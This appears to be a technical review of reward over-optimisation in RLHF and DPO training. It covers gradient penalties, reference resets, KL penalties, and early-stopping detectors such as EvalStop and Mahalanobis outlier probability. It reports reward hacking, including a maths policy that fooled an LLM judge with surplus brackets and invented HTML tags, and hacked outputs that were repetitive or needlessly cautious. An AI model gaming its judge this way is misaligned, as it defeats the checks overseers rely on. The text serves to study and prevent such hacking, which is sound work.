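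They then tested whether a weaker penalty would work as well as resets, as the derivation predicts. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed β matched resets when they plotted gold reward against KL. They also tried a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i. This improved on a fixed β, but its gold reward remained below that of resets, even though both methods have the same ideal optimum in every round.

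In another comparison, the team trained one policy with resets at β = 0.3 and another without resets at β = 0.06. The theory predicted that the two would match by step 1,200. Their proxy rewards were similar by then, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. The derivation predicted the proxy score correctly, but policies with the same proxy score can differ in quality, and real training runs don't reach the exact optimum.

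The team attributes the difference to which policy each penalty measures distance from. After a reset, the penalty keeps the policy close to the one the previous round ended with, where the reward model has become fairly accurate. Under the β/i schedule, the penalty still measures distance from the original SFT model. As it weakens, the policy can leave the accurate region for any other policy equally close to the SFT model. Resets improved gold reward at a given KL, at least for this one small model, whereas the KL penalty did not in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

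### Why hacked rewards may sit on sharp peaks

The explanation links a reward model's accuracy to the shape of the reward around the policy. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often means climbing a sharp peak, where a response scores far higher than nearly identical ones. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks only when the answer has a particular format.

Suppose that the true rewards of similar responses never differ by more than g. If the proxy rewards of two similar responses differ by more than K, and K is larger than g, at least part of the difference must be an error. Let p be the probability that two responses sampled from the policy form such a pair. The team proves that the reward model's loss on the policy's responses exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

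2 · (σ(K) − σ(g))² · p

For example, if g is 0.5 and K is 3, people would prefer the better response at most 62% of the time, but the reward model predicts at least 95%. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 2 × 0.33² × 0.1, or about 0.02. A policy that produces fewer such pairs reduces this lower bound.

Trainers can't easily search for sharp pairs of responses, but they can measure sharpness in the policy's weights. Small changes to the weights lower the average proxy reward much less at a flat maximum than at a sharp one. The team proves for a simplified policy that a flatter and wider maximum in the weights gives a smaller upper bound on the probability of sharp pairs. Training can favour flat maxima by keeping the gradient's norm (its length) small, since the norm measures how steeply the average reward changes with the weights.

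The measurements on the summarisation task fit this account. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the proxy reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm fell, and so did sharpness, measured as the largest loss of reward over 32 random changes to the weights. The reward model's loss on the policy's current responses, using labels from the gold model, fell too. Stopping a round as soon as the reward levels off would therefore miss most of the benefit.

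### Penalising the gradient directly

Resets keep the gradient small only indirectly, so Ackermann and colleagues also added a penalty on the gradient norm. Let J be the policy's average proxy reward. The new objective is

J − (γ/2) · ‖gradient of J‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. There is no KL term and no reference model. The difficulty is that improving this objective requires the gradient of a squared gradient, which involves second derivatives and is expensive to compute exactly for a large model.

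The team used a finite-difference estimate instead. It has four steps:

1. Sample responses, score them and compute g₁, the gradient of the loss (the loss is −J, so lowering it raises the reward).
2. Move the weights a small trial step, ε·g₁, in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Compute the gradient again at this point, using the same responses, and call it g₂.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with g₁ + γ·(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

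Suppose g₁ = 1 for a single weight, with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.01. If g₂ is 0.98, the slope is gentler on the low-reward side, so it gets steeper towards higher reward. The combined gradient is 1 + 0.01 × (−0.02)/0.001 = 0.8, so the policy approaches the steep region more slowly. If g₂ is 1.02, the slope flattens towards higher reward, and the combined gradient rises to 1.2.

Strictly, computing g₂ requires new responses from the policy after the trial step. Reusing the old responses took less computation and worked at least as well in most of a small set of tests. In one maths experiment, the extra gradient lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while sampling the responses took 7.4 seconds.

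The team compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the trained policies against reference answers.

| Win rate on AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
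| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers stopped all these runs early, based on the win rate during training, so the table reports even the runs without a penalty near their best. The gradient penalty therefore improved results beyond what early stopping achieved alone. The table doesn't show how far each policy would have declined in a longer run. A developer using this procedure would also need a trusted judge to measure the win rate throughout training.

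The gradient penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was less than two points for the two smaller models and more than six for the largest, where the team tried only two values of β. The team repeated the whole pipeline twice for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with new SFT and reward models. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. But with the most accurate of the three reward models, resets did best, at 42.4% against 40.2% for the gradient penalty.

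### The same maths problems with a program and a model as judge

The team's experiments on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, more directly test the argument for dropping the KL penalty. They trained the same models once with a program checking the answers and once with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as judge. The judge received the correct answer and rated the response's correctness from 1 to 5. Both set-ups gave the policy up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for following the required format. The table shows accuracy on test questions, as checked by a program.

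| | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered accuracy for the smaller model and made little difference for the larger one. When a model judged them, training the larger model without a penalty almost destroyed its ability to solve the problems. The judge had access to the correct answer, but the 0.5-billion-parameter policy still learned to confuse it by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The gradient norm rose as the reward hacking began, so it could serve as a warning signal.

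The gradient penalty also compensated for a weak judge. With the penalty, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge reached about the same accuracy as one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no penalty.

The comparison with KL is less decisive than it looks in the table, because the team tuned neither penalty for the maths experiments and used a β of 0.05, 500 times NVIDIA's value. A weaker KL penalty might have reduced accuracy less with the program, but it might also have protected the judge less.

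Accuracy can decline during training even when the checker is reliable. On MATH, a harder set of problems with a program as checker, the gradient penalty raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.3% to 57.6%, compared with 54.8% without a penalty. The researchers grouped the test questions by how well the model did on similar questions before training. Without a penalty, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group kept rising slightly. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest group reached 16.2%. The researchers regard the focus on easy questions as a form of reward hacking. It could also be overfitting, since accuracy on test questions fell in four of the five groups and the checker presumably judged individual answers correctly.

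### Where the argument may fail

The proof that links flat maxima to accurate rewards assumes that responses vary continuously and that the policy adds normally distributed noise to an average response. Text is discrete, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it by meaning, perhaps using a language model's internal representations. The proof also assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards, which is doubtful in maths, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The evidence for the method on language models is therefore experimental, and all the experiments used policies of at most 3 billion parameters.

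The researchers also acknowledge that a wrong peak can be flat, in which case the gradient penalty might steer the policy towards the error and a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They didn't see this happen, but errors in the preference labels could plausibly cause it. The labellers in OpenAI's 2019 experiment favoured copied sentences in general rather than a particular wording. A reward model trained on their choices would probably give high scores to a wide range of copied summaries, so a penalty on sharp peaks would do little to discourage copying.

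## Detecting reward hacking during a run and stopping it

A penalty on KL or on the gradient norm can slow the decline in quality, but a developer still has to decide when to end a run. The proxy reward does not show when quality is starting to decline. Earlier experiments suggested that the score of a held-out reward model or a rising gradient norm might show this. The four rules in the table use other signals.

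| Rule | Signal | Trigger | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained RLHF | Average score on each part of the reward | The score beyond which quality fell in earlier runs | GPT-2 on everyday dialogue |
| Mahalanobis outlier probability | Share of responses unlike those of the SFT model | A sharp rise | Four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| EvalStop | Score on an external evaluation | k falls in a row | A simulator |
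| Uncertainty-guided checkpoint selection | Reward on the questions the model is least sure about | The highest value among saved checkpoints | Maths problems, models of up to about 1 billion parameters |

### Holding each reward at its turning point

Developers often build a reward by adding scores for different aspects of the text. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, point out that early stopping works poorly for such rewards, because each score may stop tracking quality at a different time. They call the value of a score beyond which true quality falls the "proxy point". Their method trains the policy until each score reaches its proxy point and then holds that score there.

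The experiment tested the idea on GPT-2, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One score measured how closely the wording matched the real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as informing or asking. An average of other automatic measures of wording and variety stood in for human judgement.

The team found the proxy points by training five policies on each score alone, without a KL penalty, and tracking the evaluation measure throughout, which rose and then fell in both cases. Because the two scores are correlated, raising one also changes the other. The team therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation measure as a function of both scores and took its highest point, which differed from the two separate peaks. Policies aimed at this joint point did better than those aimed at the separate points.

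The final run keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model, on condition that each score's average equals its proxy point. Each score has a weight μ, called a Lagrange multiplier, which training adjusts along with the policy:

μ_new = μ + η · (proxy point − current average)

Here η is a step size. The weight grows when the score is too low and shrinks when it is too high. The weight can become negative, and training then pushes the score back down. In the earlier three-response example, true value peaks when the average proxy reward is about 1.6. With η = 0.1, an average of 1.2 would raise the weight by 0.04, and an average of 1.8 would lower it by 0.02.

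With a single reward model, this method amounts to searching for the β that gives a chosen average reward. The policy with the lowest KL at that reward is the exact solution of the RLHF objective for some β, and the weight μ settles at 1/β. OpenAI's 2019 controller targeted a chosen KL instead. Developers can tie the target reward to quality if they have measured the proxy point.

The method beat ordinary PPO, even though PPO got ten runs to tune its weights, as many as were used to find the proxy points. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long. A variant that never let the weights become negative overshot one of the targets and ended slightly worse. When the targets were 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off lower. When they were 10% too high, the policy over-optimised.

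Ten full runs before the real one require a lot of computing for a large model, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the proxy points within a single run of twice the usual length. They used a search procedure to choose targets, trained the policy to reach them, measured quality and used the results to choose better targets. This worked well and saved a lot of computing, but the range of reachable targets was narrow, so the first guesses may already have included a good one.

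Both versions need repeated measurements of true quality, and the researchers suggest pausing training now and then to get them from human raters. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single learned reward model and uses a gold model to locate the proxy point. With one reward model, the method may add little, because a developer who can measure quality that often could simply stop training when it falls. The method helps mainly when there are several scores that peak at different times. A proxy point also might not carry over to a different training procedure, since Ackermann and colleagues found that policies with similar proxy scores could differ in gold score.

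### Responses unlike the SFT model's

The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) can be computed without measuring quality during the run. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) computes it from the internal representation of a reward model called InfoRM.

An ordinary reward model computes its score from a long list of numbers that represent the text. InfoRM first compresses that list to 128 or 256 numbers, which form its latent space, and adds random noise to them. Its training loss for one preference pair is

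−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) + λ · (information kept about y_w and y_l)

The second term is the KL divergence between each response's noisy representation and a standard normal distribution, which would contain no information about the response. Any detail that InfoRM keeps adds to the loss, so it tends to discard details that don't help to predict preferences. Length is one such detail, and policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained against an ordinary reward model.

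To compute the MOP, developers first pass a set of the SFT model's responses through InfoRM and record the mean m and covariance matrix S of their representations. For each new response from the policy, with representation s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (s − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s − m)

D² measures how far a response is from the mean SFT response, relative to how much SFT responses vary in each direction. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers that, across SFT responses, are uncorrelated and have means of zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A response at (2, 0) has a D² of 1, and a response at (0, 2) has a D² of 16. Both are two units from the mean, but the second differs from it in a direction where SFT responses vary much less.

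If the SFT representations follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability (the p-value) that an SFT response would lie at least as far out. For representations made up of two numbers, the p-value is exp(−D²/2), which is 0.61 for the first response and 0.0003 for the second. Miao and colleagues count a response as an outlier if its p-value is below 0.01, and the MOP is the share of responses that are outliers.

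About 1% of normal responses will therefore count as outliers, or about 10 in a sample of 1,000, give or take 3, so 20 outliers would be suspicious. The true baseline may be higher than 1% because the team discards the most distant SFT representations to make the rest look more normally distributed, which probably makes the covariance too small and the distances too large. The baseline also assumes that good responses stay where the SFT model's were, even though training is meant to change them.

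The team tested the signal on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 sets of prompts. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. The hacked responses were clear outliers, while the policy's other responses stayed close to the SFT model's. During training against an ordinary reward model, the MOP started low and then rose sharply. Neither straight-line distance nor the angle between representations separated the hacked responses as clearly. The hacked responses also didn't stand out in an ordinary reward model's latent space, so the method requires training an InfoRM model even if the policy learns from a different reward model. *InfoRM* (2024), the earlier conference paper on the method, used a different indicator from the same latent space.

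The team trained Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model and used the MOP to decide when to stop. In GPT-4's evaluations, the stopped policy was much better than one trained to the end, and it also beat one trained with a KL penalty. The comparison with the KL penalty was fair in one respect, because the team had picked the penalty's coefficient from eight values between 0.0001 and 1. But both sets of test prompts asked for helpful answers, and a KL penalty did comparatively badly on those. Against the KL-penalised policy, an InfoRM-trained Llama2-7B won 64% of comparisons and lost 10% on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. It won only 35% and lost 28% on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, where reward hacking was more common, so early stopping might not have beaten the KL penalty on harmlessness prompts.

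Miao and colleagues also don't say what level of MOP triggered the stop. A developer would have to choose one, perhaps by watching for a jump above the level seen early in the run.

The labels also limit the evidence, because they cover only repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance, which are easy to see and change a response a great deal. A fluent answer with false facts would not have met any of the three criteria. InfoRM also learns from the same human preferences as other reward models, so it keeps whatever the labellers rewarded. The copied sentences in OpenAI's 2019 summaries might therefore not have stood out.

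The same distance can serve as a penalty during training, by subtracting γ·D from the reward for each response. Added to InfoRM, this penalty did better than a KL penalty on all the prompts tested, though by less on harmlessness prompts. The MOP also helped to set γ, because it rose late in training when γ was below 0.1. A value of 0.1 also gave the best win rate. However, a developer who trains with this penalty can no longer use the MOP as an independent check, because the policy is learning to keep its responses from becoming outliers.

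### Counting falls in an evaluation score

A simpler approach is to run an external evaluation at regular intervals and stop when the score keeps falling. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for cloud platforms where many customers' training jobs share the same GPUs. If the score falls from one evaluation to the next k times in a row (k = 2 by default), the platform ends the job, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the GPUs to someone else.

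All the results come from simulated training runs. The simulator generates 200 jobs, 80% of them RLHF, and evaluates each RLHF job after every 15% of its training. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through and then falls, a pattern based on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In the other 40%, the healthy runs, the score rises until the end, apart from noise.

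Two rules that need no evaluation score serve as baselines for EvalStop. One stops every RLHF job at a fixed point, either 50% or 65% of the way through. The other stops a job when its training loss has improved by less than 2% over three checkpoints. In the table, precision is the share of stopped jobs that were hacking the reward, and recall is the share of hacking jobs that the rule stopped.

| | Precision | Recall | False positives |
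|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop | 98% | 99% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point | 57% | 100% | 65% |
| Loss plateau | 57% | 38% | 25% |

The loss rule fails because the simulated loss levels off at about the same time in hacking and healthy runs. The fixed-point rule catches every hacking run only because it stops every run, healthy ones included. It also frees up GPUs fastest, so a platform operator who judged the rules only by speed would choose it.

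Zhang and colleagues describe the false-positive column as the share of healthy RLHF runs that each rule stops, but the rule that stops every RLHF job would then score 100%, not 65%. The 65% makes sense if the healthy group also includes the roughly 40 jobs of other kinds, which this rule leaves alone. In that case, EvalStop wrongly stops about 2.3% of healthy RLHF runs instead of 1.5%, which is still very few.

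A larger k causes fewer false alarms but delays stopping. If a run has levelled off and its scores differ only through independent random errors, the rule still stops it when k + 1 scores in a row happen to be in falling order. Any k + 1 scores can come in (k + 1)! equally likely orders, and only one of them falls throughout, so the chance is 1/(k + 1)!. The chance of a false alarm is higher over a longer stretch. The last column assumes an evaluation every 500 steps.

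| k | Chance for one set of k + 1 scores | Chance of a false alarm within ten scores | Shortest delay after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | almost 100% | 500 steps |
| 2 | 17% | 77% | 1,000 steps |
| 3 | 4% | 23% | 1,500 steps |
| 4 | 0.8% | 4% | 2,000 steps |

The delay can be longer, because a single score that is high by chance resets the counter. If quality falls by 0.02 between evaluations and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, about a quarter of the evaluations will show a rise.

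A rule with k = 2 would therefore stop most runs that stay level for ten evaluations. EvalStop's false-positive rate is so much lower partly because the healthy runs in the simulator never stop improving. Since the platform keeps the best checkpoint, stopping a level run does little harm unless the run would have started improving again, in which case those gains are lost.

In the simulator, about 92 jobs involved reward hacking. EvalStop stopped 127 jobs with k = 1, 93 with k = 2, 57 with k = 3 and only 2 with k = 4. So k = 1 stopped at least 35 jobs wrongly, and k = 3 missed at least 35 hacking jobs. Larger values of k miss jobs because a run that peaks 60% of the way through has very few evaluations left. More frequent evaluation would allow a larger k, and it also saves more compute at the same k. With k = 2, evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned compute, compared with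 10% at the default interval and less than 1% when evaluating every 30%.

Noise weakens the rule gradually. With a random error of standard deviation 0.05, precision fell to 91% and recall to 89%, and at 0.12 they were 81% and 70%. The simulated errors were independent between checkpoints, but real evaluations often reuse the same questions, so their errors may be correlated. The researchers expect this to cause more false alarms. The rule has not yet been replayed on recorded training runs, which they describe as the main validation still missing.

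Even on real runs, the rule would detect only what the evaluation measures. A benchmark of maths problems would not reveal that a chat model had started to flatter its users.

### Choosing a checkpoint from the training log

External evaluations take time and need suitable questions. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead score checkpoints with data that GRPO training already produces. They assume that the best checkpoint is the one that does best on the hardest questions, and they treat a question as hard if the model is unsure of its answers.

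These experiments logged eight answers to each question and the probability of every token. The uncertainty of an answer is the average of −log(probability) over its tokens. For example, an answer with two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, has an uncertainty of (0.11 + 0.69)/2 = 0.40. Averaging keeps long answers from counting as uncertain just because they are long.

To score a checkpoint, the method:

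1. collects all questions from the last 100 training steps
2. averages the uncertainty of the eight answers to each question
3. keeps the most uncertain few per cent, usually between 3% and 10%
4. averages the rewards of the answers to those questions.

The rule selects the checkpoint with the highest score. Difficulty depends on the model's current state, so a question that was hard early in the run may not count as hard later. A window of 10 steps worked about as well as one of 100, so developers could apply the rule during a run and keep only the best checkpoint so far.

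The team trained three models of 0.5 to about 1 billion parameters on each of three sets of maths problems. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 100 steps. They repeated each run with three random seeds and tested the chosen checkpoints on four maths benchmarks. The table averages the published accuracies over the nine combinations of model and training data.

| Checkpoint chosen by | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
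|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 38.3% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| Validation reward | 38.2% | 6.3% | 9.6% | 19.8% |
| Taking the last one | 37.6% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 20.4% |
| Reward on uncertain questions | 39.1% | 6.7% | 10.5% | 23.1% |

Across all four benchmarks, the new rule was about 1.4 percentage points better than choosing a checkpoint by training or validation reward. It was best or tied for best in 20 of 36 comparisons. The older rules did no better on average than taking the last checkpoint, so these runs showed little sign of a late decline.

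Most of the gain comes from AMC 2023, which has only 50 problems, so each one counts for 2 percentage points. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain over either reward-based rule was about 0.7 points. The MATH-500 figure is also slightly inflated, because the team used accuracy on MATH-500 to decide what share of questions to keep. The validation rule may also have been at a disadvantage, because the team made the validation sets only as large as the training window.

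The score is noisy because it is based on few questions. With eight questions per step, a 100-step window contains 800 questions, and the top 3% is 24 questions with 192 answers in total. If 30% of those answers receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the score has a standard error of roughly 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on how similar the answers to each question are. Checkpoints from the same run may differ by less than that.

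The focus on hard questions could still help catch a decline that an average over all questions might hide, like the one Ackermann and colleagues saw on the hardest MATH problems.

This rule is less suitable for RLHF. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on maths problems with checkable answers, where a higher reward usually means a better answer. With a learned reward model, the rule would still average proxy rewards, only over fewer questions. If the policy had learned to exploit the reward model on difficult prompts, the rule would favour the checkpoints that exploited it most successfully.

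### When the gains have ended but quality hasn't fallen

A developer may want to stop a run simply because it has stopped improving. In *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems. The reward rose slowly over the first tenth of the run, rose quickly over the second tenth, and then levelled off. About 70 to 80% of the gain came before this plateau. Some improvement continued afterwards, but training beyond 70 to 80% of an epoch (one pass through the data) added almost nothing.

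They propose stopping when the recent gain is a small enough share of the total gain:

(average reward now − average reward k steps ago) / (average reward now − average reward at the start) ≤ δ

Here k is a number of training steps, and δ is the threshold. If the reward started at 0.20 and rose from 0.59 to 0.60 over the last k steps, the ratio is 0.01/0.40, or 2.5%. This is below a threshold of 5%, so the run would end. The paper leaves the choice of k and δ open.

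The researchers also suggest a general formula for the reward curve, which developers could use early in a run to predict the plateau. Its shape is 1 − exp(−t/c), where t is training time and c depends on model size. This curve is steepest at the start, so it can't reproduce the slow first phase they observed.

The 70 to 80% figure is probably not a general rule. Ghosh and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), used one dataset and measured training reward but not accuracy on new problems. By contrast, Olmo 3 was still improving at the end of its extended run.

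A plateau rule does not protect against over-optimisation, because the proxy reward can still be rising when quality starts to fall. In the three-response example, as β falls towards 0.25, the true value peaks when the proxy reward has made only about 70% of its eventual gain. A developer who waited for the proxy to level off would pass the best policy well before stopping. The simulated loss-plateau rule had the same weakness and missed 62% of the hacking runs.

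The two situations also call for different checkpoints. If the gains have ended and quality is steady, the latest checkpoint is as good as any, and stopping only saves computing. If quality has fallen, the developer needs to return to a checkpoint saved near the peak. The developer can't tell these cases apart from a level reward alone. Nor does a level reward mean that further training is useless, since the reference resets in Ackermann and colleagues' runs produced most of their benefit after the proxy reward had levelled off.

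## Over-optimisation without a reward model: DPO, IPO and SLiC on summarisation

Most of the warning signs tried in reinforcement learning come from a reward score or from inside a reward model. DPO training has neither, but its output quality can rise and fall in the same way. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues measured this for the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses.

The researchers used about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries from OpenAI's earlier summarisation work, and Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each of the three model sizes with each of the three losses at seven values of β, for a total of 63 runs. Every run started from a model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries, and passed through the pairs once. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset, and did the same for four checkpoints within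 each run.

### A peak within the first pass through the data

Under all three losses, the win rate rose with KL up to a point and then fell. Runs with a smaller β finished further from the reference model, and those that finished furthest away had lower win rates than those at intermediate distances. The win rate also rose and then fell within individual runs. When β was small, it usually peaked after about 25% of the data, then fell while KL kept growing.

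At that stage the model had seen no pair twice, so repeated passes over the same data can't explain the decline. With 128 pairs per update, a quarter of the data is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. The position of the peak is approximate because the team evaluated so few checkpoints. A win rate based on 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small drop in one run could be chance. The pattern is convincing mainly because it recurred across losses and model sizes.

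The smallest model did worst. At the same β, it reached a much higher KL than the larger models, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation. In the RLHF experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, policy size hardly affected when over-optimisation began, but larger reward models delayed it. These results may be compatible, because a DPO policy also serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

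The team then fitted the reinforcement-learning curve from those experiments to win rates instead of gold rewards. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the curve. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n is also a quadratic in d, so the results don't favour the reinforcement-learning formula over the best-of-n one.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the exact solution of the RLHF objective raises proxy reward by β times the sum of two KL divergences, from policy to reference and from reference to policy. In the earlier three-response example with β = 1, the divergences of 0.32 and 0.33 nats add up to the 0.65 gain in proxy reward. The gain is therefore not generally proportional to the square root of KL, which is a theoretical reason to treat the fitted curve as a convenient description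 rather than a law.

### Loss and ranking accuracy did not predict the win rate

Developers can compute a DPO policy's loss and its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the margin is positive, without generating any text. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak positive correlation for IPO, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and better summaries, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss did not predict win rate any better than ranking accuracy did.

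Both measures depend on the policy's probabilities for responses already in the dataset, whereas the judge evaluates responses the policy generates. Ranking accuracy is also the same whether the margin is 0.1 or 50, so it can stay level while the policy changes a lot.

### The argument for a fixed margin

Before these experiments, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) had argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that β can fail to keep a DPO policy near the reference. If people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can match that 100% win rate only if the gap between the two rewards is infinite. The optimal policy depends on this gap divided by β, which is still infinite, so the policy never produces the losing response, however large β is.

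Few real preferences are unanimous, but a dataset with one label per pair makes every preference look unanimous. Extra labels only partly help, because if 80% of people prefer a response, three labellers will still all choose it about half the time. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust in practice because reward models don't fit such labels perfectly. The models' scores stay finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect.

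IPO removes the incentive to increase the margin forever. If m is the margin, the two losses for one pair are

DPO: −log σ(β·m)

IPO: (m − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. The table compares the losses at that margin and at a much larger one.

| Margin | Change in the ratio of preferred to rejected probability | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | multiplied by 148 | 0.474 | 0 |
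| 20 | multiplied by 485 million | 0.127 | 225 |

DPO's loss is lower at the larger margin and would be lower still at a margin of 50. IPO's loss rises steeply once the margin passes 5, so training pulls the policy back towards the reference. Azar and colleagues work out the optimal policy when the reference model produces two responses equally often and one is always preferred. Under DPO, the preferred response has a probability of 100% for every β. Under IPO, its probability is σ(1/(2β)), which is 99.3% for β = 0.1, 62% for β = 1 and 51% for β = 10.

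### How far the experiment supported IPO

In the summarisation runs, IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO and SLiC at the same β, and it was less prone to over-optimisation. The 6.9-billion-parameter IPO model showed little or no decline.

Part of this advantage may come from β having a different effect in each loss. Rafailov and colleagues used a version of IPO with a target margin of 1/β, twice the original, but its loss is still lowest at a smaller margin than DPO's when labels disagree. If 73% of the labels on a pair favour one response, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1/β and this version of IPO's at 0.46/β. Runs with the same β are therefore not equally constrained, and the large IPO model may have avoided the decline simply because it never drifted far enough.

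Comparing quality at equal KL avoids this problem. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that DPO, IPO, SLiC and other losses in the same family achieve similar trade-offs between regularisation and performance, though the best settings may differ. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes DPO and IPO similarly. A developer who switches from DPO to IPO without retuning β may get a safer run, but a larger β under DPO might have done as well.

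SLiC also doesn't fit the argument well. Its loss, max(0, 1 − β·m), is zero for any margin above 1/β, so it gives no incentive to widen the margin further. If that incentive were the main cause of the decline, SLiC should have done better than DPO, but the two performed similarly. However, unlike IPO, SLiC doesn't reduce a margin that has grown too large, which could explain the difference between SLiC's and IPO's results.

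The claim that β has no effect on DPO applies to the end point of unlimited training. In the actual runs, a larger β clearly led to a lower KL under every loss. The DPO gradient shrinks as β·m grows, so with a large β the policy soon almost stops changing, even though the loss has no minimum at any finite margin.

IPO also shares a weakness with DPO that a fixed target can't remove. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly mild assumptions that if either loss improves a policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference was already ideal, meaning that its probabilities matched human preferences. Suppose 73% of people prefer B to A, and the reference already produces B 2.7 times as often as A, which matches. The margin still starts at zero. With β = 1, DPO raises the ratio to 7.4, and IPO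 with its original target raises it to 3.4. RLHF with the same rewards and β would also end at 7.4, because its exact solution multiplies the reference probabilities in the same way as DPO's.

### How responses that nobody rated gain probability

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues instead attribute its decline to how few responses the preference pairs cover. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁸⁸ possible texts of 40 tokens, and the dataset compares only a few summaries of each post. Many policies therefore have the same loss on the pairs but assign different probabilities to other texts.

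Their smallest example has one prompt and three responses. One label prefers the first response to the second, another label prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, the average DPO loss is

½ · [−log σ(β·m) − log σ(−β·m)]

This loss is lowest when m is zero, where it equals log 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, a margin of 5 in either direction would raise it to 0.724. Minimising the loss therefore only requires the first two responses to stay equally likely. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both meet this requirement, as does every policy between them. The policy (0, 0, 1) is a limit, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) has exactly the same loss as (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the first two responses are good and the third is worthless, (0.5, 0.5, 0) always produces a good response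 and (0, 0, 1) never does.

A reward model trained on these two labels could also score the third response far too highly. But the KL penalty in RLHF applies to unrated responses too, so if all three scores were equal, the best policy would be the reference model.

The example proves only that the loss permits a bad policy. At the reference policy, the gradients from the two labels are equal and opposite, so training on both would leave the policy unchanged. To see what happens when training does change the policy, the team built a small environment in which a recurrent neural network makes three choices in a row, each from three actions, giving 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned the network on three of these sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of those three. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. The results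 for DPO were noisy, and repeated runs spread the probability differently, as expected if many solutions have the same loss. A dataset with one pair exaggerates the problem, so the experiment doesn't indicate how much probability a language model would move to sequences outside its data.

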